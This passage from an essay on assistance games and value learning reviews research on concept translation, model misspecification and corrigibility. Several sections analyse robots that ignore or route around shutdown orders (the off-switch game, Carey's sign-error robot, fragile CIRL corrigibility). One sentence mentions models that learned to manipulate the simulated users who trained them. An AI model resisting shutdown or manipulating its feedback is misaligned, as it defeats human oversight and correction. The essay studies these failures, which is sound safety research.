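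A defender of assistance games could reply that the robot needs only the combined function R(φ(s), a; θ) over its own states, which it could learn directly from the human's reactions without learning her concepts. This works for drinks the robot has already served, but it will extend the function to new drinks using its own categories. Whether she would extend it the same way depends on how well her categories match the robot's.

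### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent that replaces its model can face an ontological crisis, because its goal may not fit the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. An agent like AIXI avoids such crises because its goal concerns only its own inputs, but de Blanc rejects that solution because the agent may then manipulate those inputs.

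De Blanc's own method translates the goal. The old model has a utility function U over its states. The agent looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state, written U∘φ, is the average utility of the old states it maps to. To choose φ, the agent also looks for a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, and tries to make each model able to simulate the other. Let the matrices T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ describe what action x does in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ describe what the agent's sensors show in each state. The agent wants

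φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ for every action x, and A₀ φ ≈ A₁,

and the same with the two models exchanged. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The table gives the best map de Blanc's program found. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third of the four old places.

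| Place in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place it maps to | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the result most people would expect. For the other goal, it picks the place next to the right end and gives the middle half of the full score. This is reasonable, but someone who wanted to stand just right of the centre for the view might disagree.

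The method matches states by what they predict, which may not be what the person cares about. Suppose the old model contains tea and coffee, the new one adds rooibos, and the sensors register only whether a drink smells of leaves or of roasting. Rooibos then maps to tea and gets tea's full value. If the sensors also registered how well the drinker slept, rooibos would match neither old drink well, even if she never cared about sleep. The method also cannot distinguish two old states that look the same and have the same consequences. If a happy ghost and an unhappy ghost leave identical traces, swapping them in the map reverses their values but changes nothing the method measures.

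De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical for large ones. It is also harder to apply in an assistance game, because De Blanc's agent translates its own goal and starts from its own old model, whereas a robot has to work out the human's model from what she does.

### When the human leaves something out

Someone standing in a bike lane may seem to want a bicycle to hit her, unless the observer considers that she may not know the lane is there. With this example, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that a robot should infer a person's concepts together with her rewards. They build on research in which people plan with a simplified picture of a task, called a construal. Formally, a construal is a set of simplified dynamics T̃. A robot that has watched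 a person follow a path ζ computes

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

Standard IRL sets T̃ equal to the true dynamics T and infers only R. Reddy and colleagues also let T̃ differ from T, but in their main experiments the robot knew the rewards while it learned the person's beliefs. Here the robot has to infer both at once.

Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much reward a robot can lose by assuming T. The loss is at most

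γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × the largest mismatch between T and T̃,

where |R|max is the largest reward in size and the mismatch runs from 0 to 2. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 90 times the mismatch. But total discounted reward then lies between −10 and 10, so no loss can exceed 20, and the bound says something new only if the mismatch is below about 0.22. It allows for large losses without showing that they are common.

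They therefore tested the idea in simulated mazes. Each maze contained blocks that looked like obstacles, but some blocks had lighter squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. Rane and colleagues compare the notches to unlocked buildings in a city. A woman who prefers the bakery may buy coffee at a fast-food restaurant because she doesn't know she can reach the bakery through one of these buildings.

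In the hardest case, the walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but did not know about notches. The walker could reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes and went to the yellow one in the other two. Standard IRL inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The model that inferred construals and rewards together correctly identified the preference for pink.

Rane and colleagues showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly said that the walker preferred pink, and in each of the other three cases at least 98% were right. People's judgments correlated more strongly with the joint model (0.97) than with standard IRL (0.76). The correlations are based on only four cases, so the 70% result in the hardest case is better evidence than they are that people take each other's concepts into account.

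In the experiment, the walkers and the robot share a grid, and the designers decided in advance that notches were the feature a walker might miss. The method could therefore handle a woman who doesn't know about rooibos, as long as the robot does. It doesn't help with a concept she has and the robot lacks, because the robot builds every construal by simplifying its own model.

A later position paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), argues that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align values. This seems too strong for simple tasks. A robot whose concept of tea is wrong only about rooibos can serve tea correctly for years in a house that has none. The argument is more convincing for a robot that keeps meeting new situations or creates them itself.

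### When her reasons are missing from the robot's list

A robot that lacks one of the human's concepts might still notice that it doesn't understand her. Suppose she always wants whichever drink is hotter, but the robot's model doesn't include temperature. Over 100 mornings, she presses T 55 times and C 45 times. As in the example with the cat, a robot that assumes she hits the right key 90% of the time becomes practically certain that she wants tea.

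The mistake comes from treating her reliability, the β of the exponential rule, as known. If the robot estimates β from the same presses, the best fit is about 0.2, meaning she picks the better drink only 55% of the time. At that β, the odds for tea are about seven to one, and the assumption that she presses keys at random fits almost as well. The robot can then conclude that nothing on its list explains her behaviour.

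Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot keeps a joint belief about θ and β. If β is low for every θ, the robot treats the person's input as a sign that its hypotheses are missing something.

Researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included the distances from the cup to the table and the laptop but not the distance to the person. When people tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, the robot's confidence was low for every goal, as it should have been.

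Bobu and colleagues then changed the person's starting position but kept the start and end of the arm's route the same. Some of the routes that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop. From one of these routes, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The same would happen with rooibos. "Hot infusion of leaves" explains every press the human has made, so β is high and the robot gets no warning. The method detects a missing concept only if the robot's existing concepts fail to explain the person's behaviour.

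Bobu and colleagues' method can also raise a false alarm. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance along the whole route, so the best route brought the cup down to the table immediately. People lowered it gradually, which looked like a poor attempt even though the model included the feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a reason missing from the model from a wrong assumption about how people act. They add that when the set of hypotheses is very rich, a wrong one may fit almost any input, so the robot needs a lot of varied evidence to detect that all of them are wrong.

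The warning is useful when it works. In a second study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. When they pushed for a reason outside the robot's model, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret than one that learned equally from every push (p = 0.001). It still did not learn what people wanted, but it learned fewer things they had not meant to teach it. When the reason was in the model, the two robots' regret did not differ significantly.

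### Concepts that are certain to translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains its concepts. Suppose the human and the robot both predict how two cups from the same pot will taste. Call the two tastes X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the tastes with a latent variable, Λ^H for her and Λ^R for the robot. For example, her Λ^H might be what is in the pot. The theorem uses three conditions:

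- **Agreement on observables:** both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable is known.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ^H, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the first two conditions hold, the human can guarantee that Λ^H is a function of Λ^R if and only if Λ^H also satisfies redundancy. The guarantee covers any latent variable the robot might use that satisfies mediation.

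The two cups are independent given Λ^R, so Λ^R must contain all the information they share. If the human can tell what is in the pot from either cup, that information is shared, so Λ^R must contain it. Conversely, the robot could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable. If Λ^H has to be a function of the robot's variable in both cases, each cup must determine Λ^H.

The theorem also holds approximately. If ε bits of uncertainty about Λ^H remain after tasting one cup, and the robot's mediation is exact, then at most 2ε bits remain for someone who knows Λ^R. If the pot is equally likely to contain tea or rooibos, the initial uncertainty is one bit. If a single cup identifies the contents 99% of the time, ε is 0.08 and at most 0.16 bits remain. If it does so only 90% of the time, ε is 0.47 and the limit is 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing. Treating several cups as one observation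 would give a better guarantee.

This partly answers the worry about a robot whose states do not distinguish tea from rooibos. If the human can taste the difference and the robot predicts tastes as well as she does, its model must contain the distinction somewhere. Other standard examples are the temperature of a gas, which can be estimated from any sizeable part of the gas, and the bias of a coin, which can be estimated from either half of a long series of flips.

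The guarantee has limits that matter for the pointers problem. The two models have to agree about the observations in question, though not about everything, but a robot that knows much more than she does will often disagree with her predictions. Natural latents also don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell say. No observation determines whether a ghost is happy, so that variable fails redundancy, and things she values that leave few traces may fail it too. Finally, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find out which function of Λ^R she means by "tea".

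### Whether trained models come to share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds already share many concepts. They note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if babies had to consider every way of dividing up the world. For AI systems, they cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, their representations (the lists of numbers they compute for their inputs) converge on a shared model of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images.

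Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. They took about a thousand captioned pictures and, for each one, found the ten pictures closest to it in an image model's representation and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model's. The measure is the share of neighbours the two models have in common, and it rose with the language model's ability. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers disagree on what the representations converge to.

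Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score as more alike by chance. Some similarity scores rise with the length of the lists of numbers being compared, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend toward greater similarity in larger networks largely disappeared for scores that compare whole representations. Models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

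In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested the neighbour measure on larger collections. An image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 candidates, but 0.8% with 15 million. The overlap between two image models, or between two language models, remained stable. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

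Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) review this dispute in *From Plato to Aristotle* and argue that the studies disagree partly because some use stricter tests than others. Two models can place the same items near each other but at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between relations and distances. Shi and colleagues also question both negative results. They show that correcting a score based on the best-matching layers can itself remove a trend, and that the trend keeps its direction when fixed layers are compared. The fall in shared neighbours is at least partly due to the size of the collection, since the ten nearest items lie closer together in a larger one. They conclude that convergence of whole representations "remains open".

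*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were less alike after training (0.612 on a common similarity score) than before (0.864). The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. But Gröger and colleagues found uncorrected scores of this kind unreliable, so the comparison is weak evidence against convergence.

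Similar predictions don't guarantee similar representations either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of models that includes many language models and image classifiers. Under a mild condition, two such models that make exactly the same predictions have representations that differ only by a linear transformation. But the paper proves that models whose predictions are almost identical, as measured by KL divergence, can have very different representations. It also reports such differences between image classifiers that performed about equally well. In tests on artificial data, however, wider networks had more similar representations, which fits the idea that scale brings representations closer together.

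The relevant comparison for an assistance game is between a model and a person. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an analysis of 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments about 1,854 objects, made by people, a language model and a model that also handles images. The dimensions that explained the models' judgments, such as "animal-related", closely matched the human ones. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) likewise reports that concepts taken from a language model predict people's similarity judgments well, though less well for visual properties.

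*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models grouped the items much as people do, scoring about 0.55 at their best layer on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were poor at telling typical members of a category from untypical ones, such as an orange from a squash among fruits. For most models, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The study needed access to the models' internals, so it excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and today's strongest systems may do better.

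The evidence for shared broad categories is much stronger than the evidence for shared boundaries and fine structure. Broad categories are enough for a robot to tell tea from coffee. But rooibos is an atypical tea, and the models that Shani and colleagues tested matched people least on atypical members of a category.

### What shared concepts would settle

If capable models did converge on human concepts, a robot would be much less likely to lack a concept that the human cares about. It would be able to represent the difference between tea and rooibos, for example. Designers could look for "tea" in the robot's model and expect to find something close to what she means, and a few examples might be enough to identify it.

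Even if the human's and robot's concepts converged, the robot would not know which shared concept she had in mind. A robot and a botanist can both have the concepts "contains tea leaf" and "hot infusion of leaves", and the word "tea" on a breakfast order could still refer to either. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Something that responds to both tea and rooibos might represent tea and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "tea or rooibos" and always be right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence does not determine what a representation is about, and suggests studying how systems use their representations in tasks. For the robot, this would mean finding out why the human wants the drink, such as whether she wants caffeine, which rooibos lacks.

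Convergence would not help with ghosts either. A language model is trained on a lot of text about ghosts, so its concept may closely match the human's. The robot would then know what she means by a happy ghost, but the word would still refer to nothing in the world. The robot might comfort her or explain that ghosts do not exist, but her utility function does not determine which of these would count as helping.

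Measures of convergence also average over many items, whereas a robot that optimizes picks particular ones. Suppose a shop sells 100 hot drinks, and her concept of tea and the robot's agree on 99 of them. If the robot chose a drink at random, it would run into the disagreement 1% of the time. But if it looks for the cheapest drink it counts as tea, and that drink is rooibos, the one on which the two concepts differ, it will buy rooibos every time.

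## Whether an inexact model of the human is good enough

Defenders of assistance games can accept most of the examples, including the robot that always buys rooibos, and still deny that they matter much. Rohin Shah made this argument in reply to Flint. He wrote that all models are wrong and some are useful, and that he expects some misspecification in any system people build. When told that a system might misbehave because its model is misspecified, he wants to hear "how exactly it will misbehave" before he is convinced that he should care.

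Shah would accept the criticism if the plan were to compute an optimal pair of policies for a CIRL game and run the robot's half, mainly because CIRL fixes the reward function and people change. Designers could keep the function fixed by making it very detailed, for example by specifying that Alice likes sweet things from 2000 to 2010 and healthy things from 2010 to 2020, but he suspects that a robot that learned such a function would generalize badly. He denies, however, that the criticism applies to intelligent AI systems in general. He thinks it should not be too hard to do some good for a roughly agent-like being without doing massive harm, and that the hard part is getting an AI to want to help.

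Flint answered that a robot, unlike a researcher, can revise its model of the human only if its designers have allowed for this. This is a serious problem for Shah's maxim, which describes how scientists treat their models. A scientist can see from outside a model that it is no longer useful, whereas a robot judges usefulness by expected reward, which it calculates with that same model. Flint also called Shah's request for details "very fair", and several results now provide some of those details.

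### The off switch

One attractive conclusion people draw from CIRL is that a robot unsure of the human's goal will let her switch it off. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a version of this in a small assistance game called the off-switch game. The robot can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide.

Suppose the plan is to pour tea, which is worth 1 if she wants tea and −1 if she doesn't, and the robot gives tea a probability of p. Pouring without asking is worth

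p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes tea and she always answers correctly, she stops only the bad pours, so proposing is worth p. This is never less than either alternative, and it is more than both whenever the robot has any doubt.

Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e. Proposing is then worth

p × (1 − e) − (1 − p) × e = p − e,

which beats pouring without asking only if e is less than 1 − p. In other words, she has to be wrong less often than the robot thinks its plan is. If she errs 10% of the time, a robot that is 80% sure of tea will ask her, and one that is 95% sure will not.

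This does no harm if the robot's confidence is justified, but people want an off switch for the cases where it isn't. The robot that mistook the cat's key presses for the human's put the odds at 3.5 billion to one that she wanted tea, when she wanted coffee. By the rule above, it would let her decide only if it thought she made fewer than one mistake in 3.5 billion answers. This gives one exact answer to Shah, since a wrong human model can make a robot sure of the wrong goal, and a robot that is sure enough will treat an order to stop as a slip. When a robot stops deferring because it has nothing left to learn, researchers call this the problem of "fully updated deference".

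*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL robot shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and that the robot knows what she has observed. The second condition fails if, for example, she smells burning in the kitchen and the robot has no sense of smell.

### A sign error

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it and switch it off. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines robots whose reward function contains a mistake. In the main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, with both values of θ equally likely. The human knows θ and recommends an action, but the robot makes the choice. If it chooses the risky action, she has one chance to order a shutdown, worth 0, before the consequences arrive.

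In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ. It then expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, whatever she recommends. When she orders it to shut down, it carries on because it values shutting down at 0.

| Robot's reward function | θ | Probability | Reward if the robot weighs her order | Reward if it must obey her order |
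|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0 | 45% | 2 | 1 |
| correct | 1 | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| sign error | 0 | 5% | 2 | 0 |
| sign error | 1 | 5% | −50 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **−1.05** | **0.9** |

The fourth column shows the best the human can do with a robot that decides for itself whether to shut down. The last column is for a robot hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. She always recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway.

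Hard-coding works only while the robot has to pass the button. A faulty robot that can reach the same outcome by another route will take it, because it knows that people sometimes order a shutdown by mistake. Carey first tries a large reward for shutting down, but this makes working robots shut down too, so nobody benefits. The second patch, Armstrong's "utility indifference", gives the robot exactly the reward for shutting down that it would have expected from carrying on. This works if the detour leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot even slightly better off, for instance because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

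The 2017 theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct, so it doesn't cover this robot. The sign error is in the formula that defines what θ means. Neither value of θ makes the risky action look bad to the robot, so nothing the human does can warn it. Carey adds that a wrong prior could have the same effect.

Smriti Milli and colleagues proposed a test for misspecification in which the robot obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying if its model predicted the human badly. Carey describes a robot that wrongly passes this test because it has a single category for two different actions, one better than the other. The human always chooses the better action and the robot predicts her choice perfectly, but after the trial it always performs the worse one. A robot that cannot tell tea from rooibos would pass for the same reason.

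Adam Gleave fairly objects that any design fails if programmers make mistakes in it. He adds that, as far as he knows, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues, who proposed CIRL, never believed it would keep a robot corrigible under such errors. But people need a shutdown button most when something else has gone wrong. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove. He thinks such a system could be described within CIRL.

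*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states a more general negative result for planners that maximize expected reward under uncertainty. Such a planner receives 0 reward forever when it is off, but slightly more than 0 in some states that people consider catastrophic. It therefore gets more reward by staying in one of those states than by being off. Uncertainty about the state of the world does not fix this, because the error is in the rewards.

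### Long games, mistakes and the price of asking

Freedman and Gleave show in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that the robot's deference can also disappear when nothing is wrong with its reward function. The off-switch game assumes a single round, a human who makes no mistakes, and no penalty for asking her, and they relax these assumptions one at a time.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad, but the other might still prove useful in the remaining 99 rounds. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the other action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she orders a shutdown when she could have said "wait", the robot has nothing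 to gain by staying on.

The human's mistakes are harder to deal with. In a long game, she has to judge plans that branch many times, and the more often she misjudges them, the more willing the robot becomes to overrule her. She could approve only plans in which the robot checks with her before each small step, but a household robot that asks permission to pick up a mug, rinse a plate and touch a cushion is practically useless. If the game counts her time as a loss, the best robot sometimes acts without asking.

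A commenter doubted that having a person judge small steps is safe. If a capable AI asks someone to approve each bit it sends over the internet, she can look at every bit without understanding any of it. The same commenter thought the important assumption was that the model of the human is not misspecified, since a robot can cope with an irrational person if it knows exactly how she is irrational. The post's author agreed that misspecified human models are a severe problem, but thought it impossible to remove the misspecification entirely and preferred methods that tolerate it, perhaps by using several models at once.

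Freedman and Gleave also partly support the defence. Their disobedient robots mostly wait or ask again, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, with some behaviour close enough to avert a catastrophe. This is convincing for robots that have correct models and are only trying to stay useful. It does not apply to a robot with a wrong model, because Carey's robot does carry out the rejected plan.

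Shah's case does not depend on shutdown. He has said he saw no difference on this point between assistance games and methods that first learn a reward function and then maximize it, because the optimal policies for both would tend to avoid shutdown.

### Which errors inference can survive

None of this shows how much error a robot can tolerate in its human model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this question exactly for the standard models. Suppose a person with reward function R* behaves according to some rule g, which turns reward functions into policies, but the robot assumes a different rule f. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward function R that satisfies

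f(R) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to the error if every such R is close enough to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The weaker requires R and R* to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| What the robot assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
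| she always acts optimally | none | none |
| she follows the exponential rule | any, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | a wrong β |

They also analyse a third common model, maximum causal entropy, which assumes that a person balances reward against keeping her behaviour random. It falls between the other two.

The middle column shows why a robot whose model leaves out cats still serves the right drink in the long run if the cat that favours T makes fewer than 4/9 of the presses. The right key is then still the one pressed most often. Shah's maxim is correct here, since the model works despite being badly wrong.

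The difference between the last two columns matters when the robot cannot do everything she wants. Suppose she hits the right key 90% of the time whether a lot or a little is at stake. A robot that assumes the exponential rule infers from the equal error rates that she cares equally about getting her favourite mug and keeping nuts out of her food. It will do both when it can, but if it has time for only one, it has no reason to put keeping the nuts out first.

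Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. For example, a woman in a hurry might choose instant coffee now over filter coffee in ten minutes. If the robot assumes that she doesn't mind waiting, it will conclude that she prefers the taste of instant and pour it even when a pot of filter coffee is ready. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, because researchers usually choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily. The dynamics can be wrong because the robot misjudges what the person believes her actions do, as with the swapped key caps. Even with a correct human model, the learned reward function may give the wrong optimal policies once the dynamics change, for example when the robot moves to a different kitchen.

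These results only distinguish reward functions that have exactly the right optimal policies from those that don't. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to produce a nearly correct answer, though they leave the question of how near to later work. Their theorems therefore show which parts of the human model need care, but not how much damage a small error does. Measuring that damage requires building an assistant and testing it with people.

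### An assistant that works with real players

The best evidence for the defence is the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, because their assistant had only a rough model of the people it had to help.

The assistant's method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by searching ahead with the help of a neural network. Searching ahead is harder in an assistance game because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on a goal the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero's network therefore also predicts the human's next move and which type of block belongs in each place. PPO, a standard learning algorithm that does not learn these predictions separately, learned early on that placing blocks usually lost points. Its assistants built at most 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero's.

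Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans for training the assistant. Some learned to build as well as possible, in line with the assumption of optimal play. Others imitated five people recorded over 18 sessions. A third kind, piKL, searched for good moves but stayed close to what the recorded players would have done. The table compares four of the eight with real people. A lower prediction error means the model assigned higher probabilities to the moves people actually made when building alone.

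| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimal play (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| optimal play (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The models of optimal play built much too fast and predicted people badly. Pure imitation predicted individual moves best but built too slowly, probably because small errors added up over a session. The piKL model was also inexact, but it predicted people almost as well as pure imitation did and built at about human speed.

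They then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. In most pairings, the simulated human finished at least as much of the house as it did alone, with fewer actions. This is close to a direct test of Shah's claim, because in almost every pairing the simulated human differed from the one the assistant had trained with.

The study with real people used the AssistanceZero assistant trained with piKL. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with this assistant, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. The AssistanceZero assistant saved participants building actions and also impressed them with its response to corrections. When someone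 broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

An inexact human model was good enough for this task, but the study keeps all four stipulations because the software enforces them. The researchers also knew what every recorded player was trying to build, so they could fit the human model without guessing anyone's goal. The model's remaining errors were in how fast and how accurately people build. Skalse and Abate's results suggest that such errors are among the least harmful.

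Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would simulate the human, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain little by fooling the simulated human, because the judge would have the task description. The proposal still needs a good imitation of a human, and it trains the assistant to satisfy the judge.

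### Two theoretical results from 2026

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also keep all four stipulations. Their robot reasons about the human in stages. It first models a person who builds as if she were alone, then a naive robot that learns from that person, then a person who chooses her moves to steer the naive robot. It assumes the real human acts like this last person. They prove that this single round of reasoning is enough to yield the best possible pair of policies in games where each goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling.

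In their block game, people place a side block to signal the shape that requires a side block, and a top block to signal the shape that allows either position. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. To calculate what happens if people don't know this code, suppose that 10% of people want the first shape, that the robot knows this, and that those who build as if alone choose at random when both positions suit them.

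| Robot | Average reward with people who signal | Average reward with people who build as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| naive | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| expects signals | 2.0 | 1.1 |

When people who want the common shape happen to place a block on the side, the robot that expects signals becomes sure that they want the rare one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are right that their robot gives people more control, since anyone who knows the code can get either shape. But if the human model is inexact, the gain of 0.2 can turn into a loss of 0.7.

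Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not give the assistant a model of the human. The human and the assistant play the same one-step game many times, and the assistant learns from experience which response to each of her actions brings a high reward. The problem is like ordering drinks with a two-key keyboard in a house where people want five different drinks. The players have to settle, without talking, on which two drinks the keys stand for.

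They give efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. The average reward approaches this share faster if the players agree in advance on a code she can use to announce a new set of meanings.

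This assistant needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives, so its designers can leave out much of the game structure. The game still includes a list of human actions and a reward function written in the game's own terms. The third stipulation, a fixed θ, becomes the weaker requirement that nothing in the game influences the sequence of preferences. However, the assistant must observe its reward after every round, which a CIRL robot never does. In a physical kitchen, that reward would have to arrive through a device the assistant could tamper with. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm, which replaces the assumption about how she behaves.

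### Common sense and the keyboard

In the comments on *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, Shah gave another defence, which doesn't depend on assistance games. He expected developers to build AI systems with common sense, because useful tasks require it, and thought that common sense already deals with most or all of the problems that come from humans being embedded. For example, someone with common sense wouldn't mistake a cat's typing for an order. Developers would still have to make sure that an AI uses its common sense when it interprets instructions, and that it isn't trying to deceive them.

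Wentworth answered that people can solve these problems without knowing how to build the solution into a machine, and expected that doing so would take a theoretical breakthrough. Shah thought an AI could learn the solution, because common sense helps with prediction. For example, an AI that hears someone say "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce" will better predict how many packets are in the bag if it recognizes the exaggeration. Toddlers are also often too literal, and they learn not to be.

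Wentworth then returned to the keyboard example. If the keyboard suddenly starts sending random symbols, a person would conclude that no human is typing. But if the AI's objective refers to the keyboard, the AI has no reason to give the human's input more weight than the noise. It can still act on the input even if it knows that, for example, a cat is typing.

Shah agreed that an AI which maximizes numbers from a keyboard would behave this way. He hoped that developers would instead train AI by rewarding it for following instructions in ways that people approve of. Such training might most naturally produce a policy of predicting what a real person would think of each action and choosing accordingly. Wentworth objected that the most accurate prediction of people's recorded approval would come from simulating someone at a keyboard, including everything that can go wrong there. Shah replied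 that training would not find this policy because it is so complex, and that predicting what the person wants takes much less computation. He called this an empirical prediction that nobody could be sure of in advance and that would not hold for arbitrarily powerful systems. Wentworth agreed with all of that.

Nearly seven years later, Shah looks right about knowledge. Language models were trained mostly to predict text, without any theory of embedded agency, and they interpret the remark about hot sauce correctly and follow instructions in everyday language. They still handle borderline cases of some concepts worse than people do, but if someone tells a current model that a cat has just walked over her keyboard, it can work out which characters to ignore.

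The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether models act on what they know. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles that Anthropic, Claude's developer, has set out for it. Training on cases resembling the test improved the model's results on that test but not on separate audits.

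This supports Shah's hope that good conduct can spread well beyond the training examples. It also supports Wentworth's worry, because the training that aimed most directly at the measured behaviour improved little besides the measurement. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less optimistic than Shah. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The models that learned to manipulate the simulated users whose feedback trained them are a further warning, since that feedback had the same role as the keyboard.

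Wentworth's objection therefore survives in a narrower form. Designers no longer need a theory to give an AI the concept of what a person means, but they do need training that makes the AI act on that concept, even where the training signal differs from what the person means. They cannot yet rely on having such training.

### The split that engineers build

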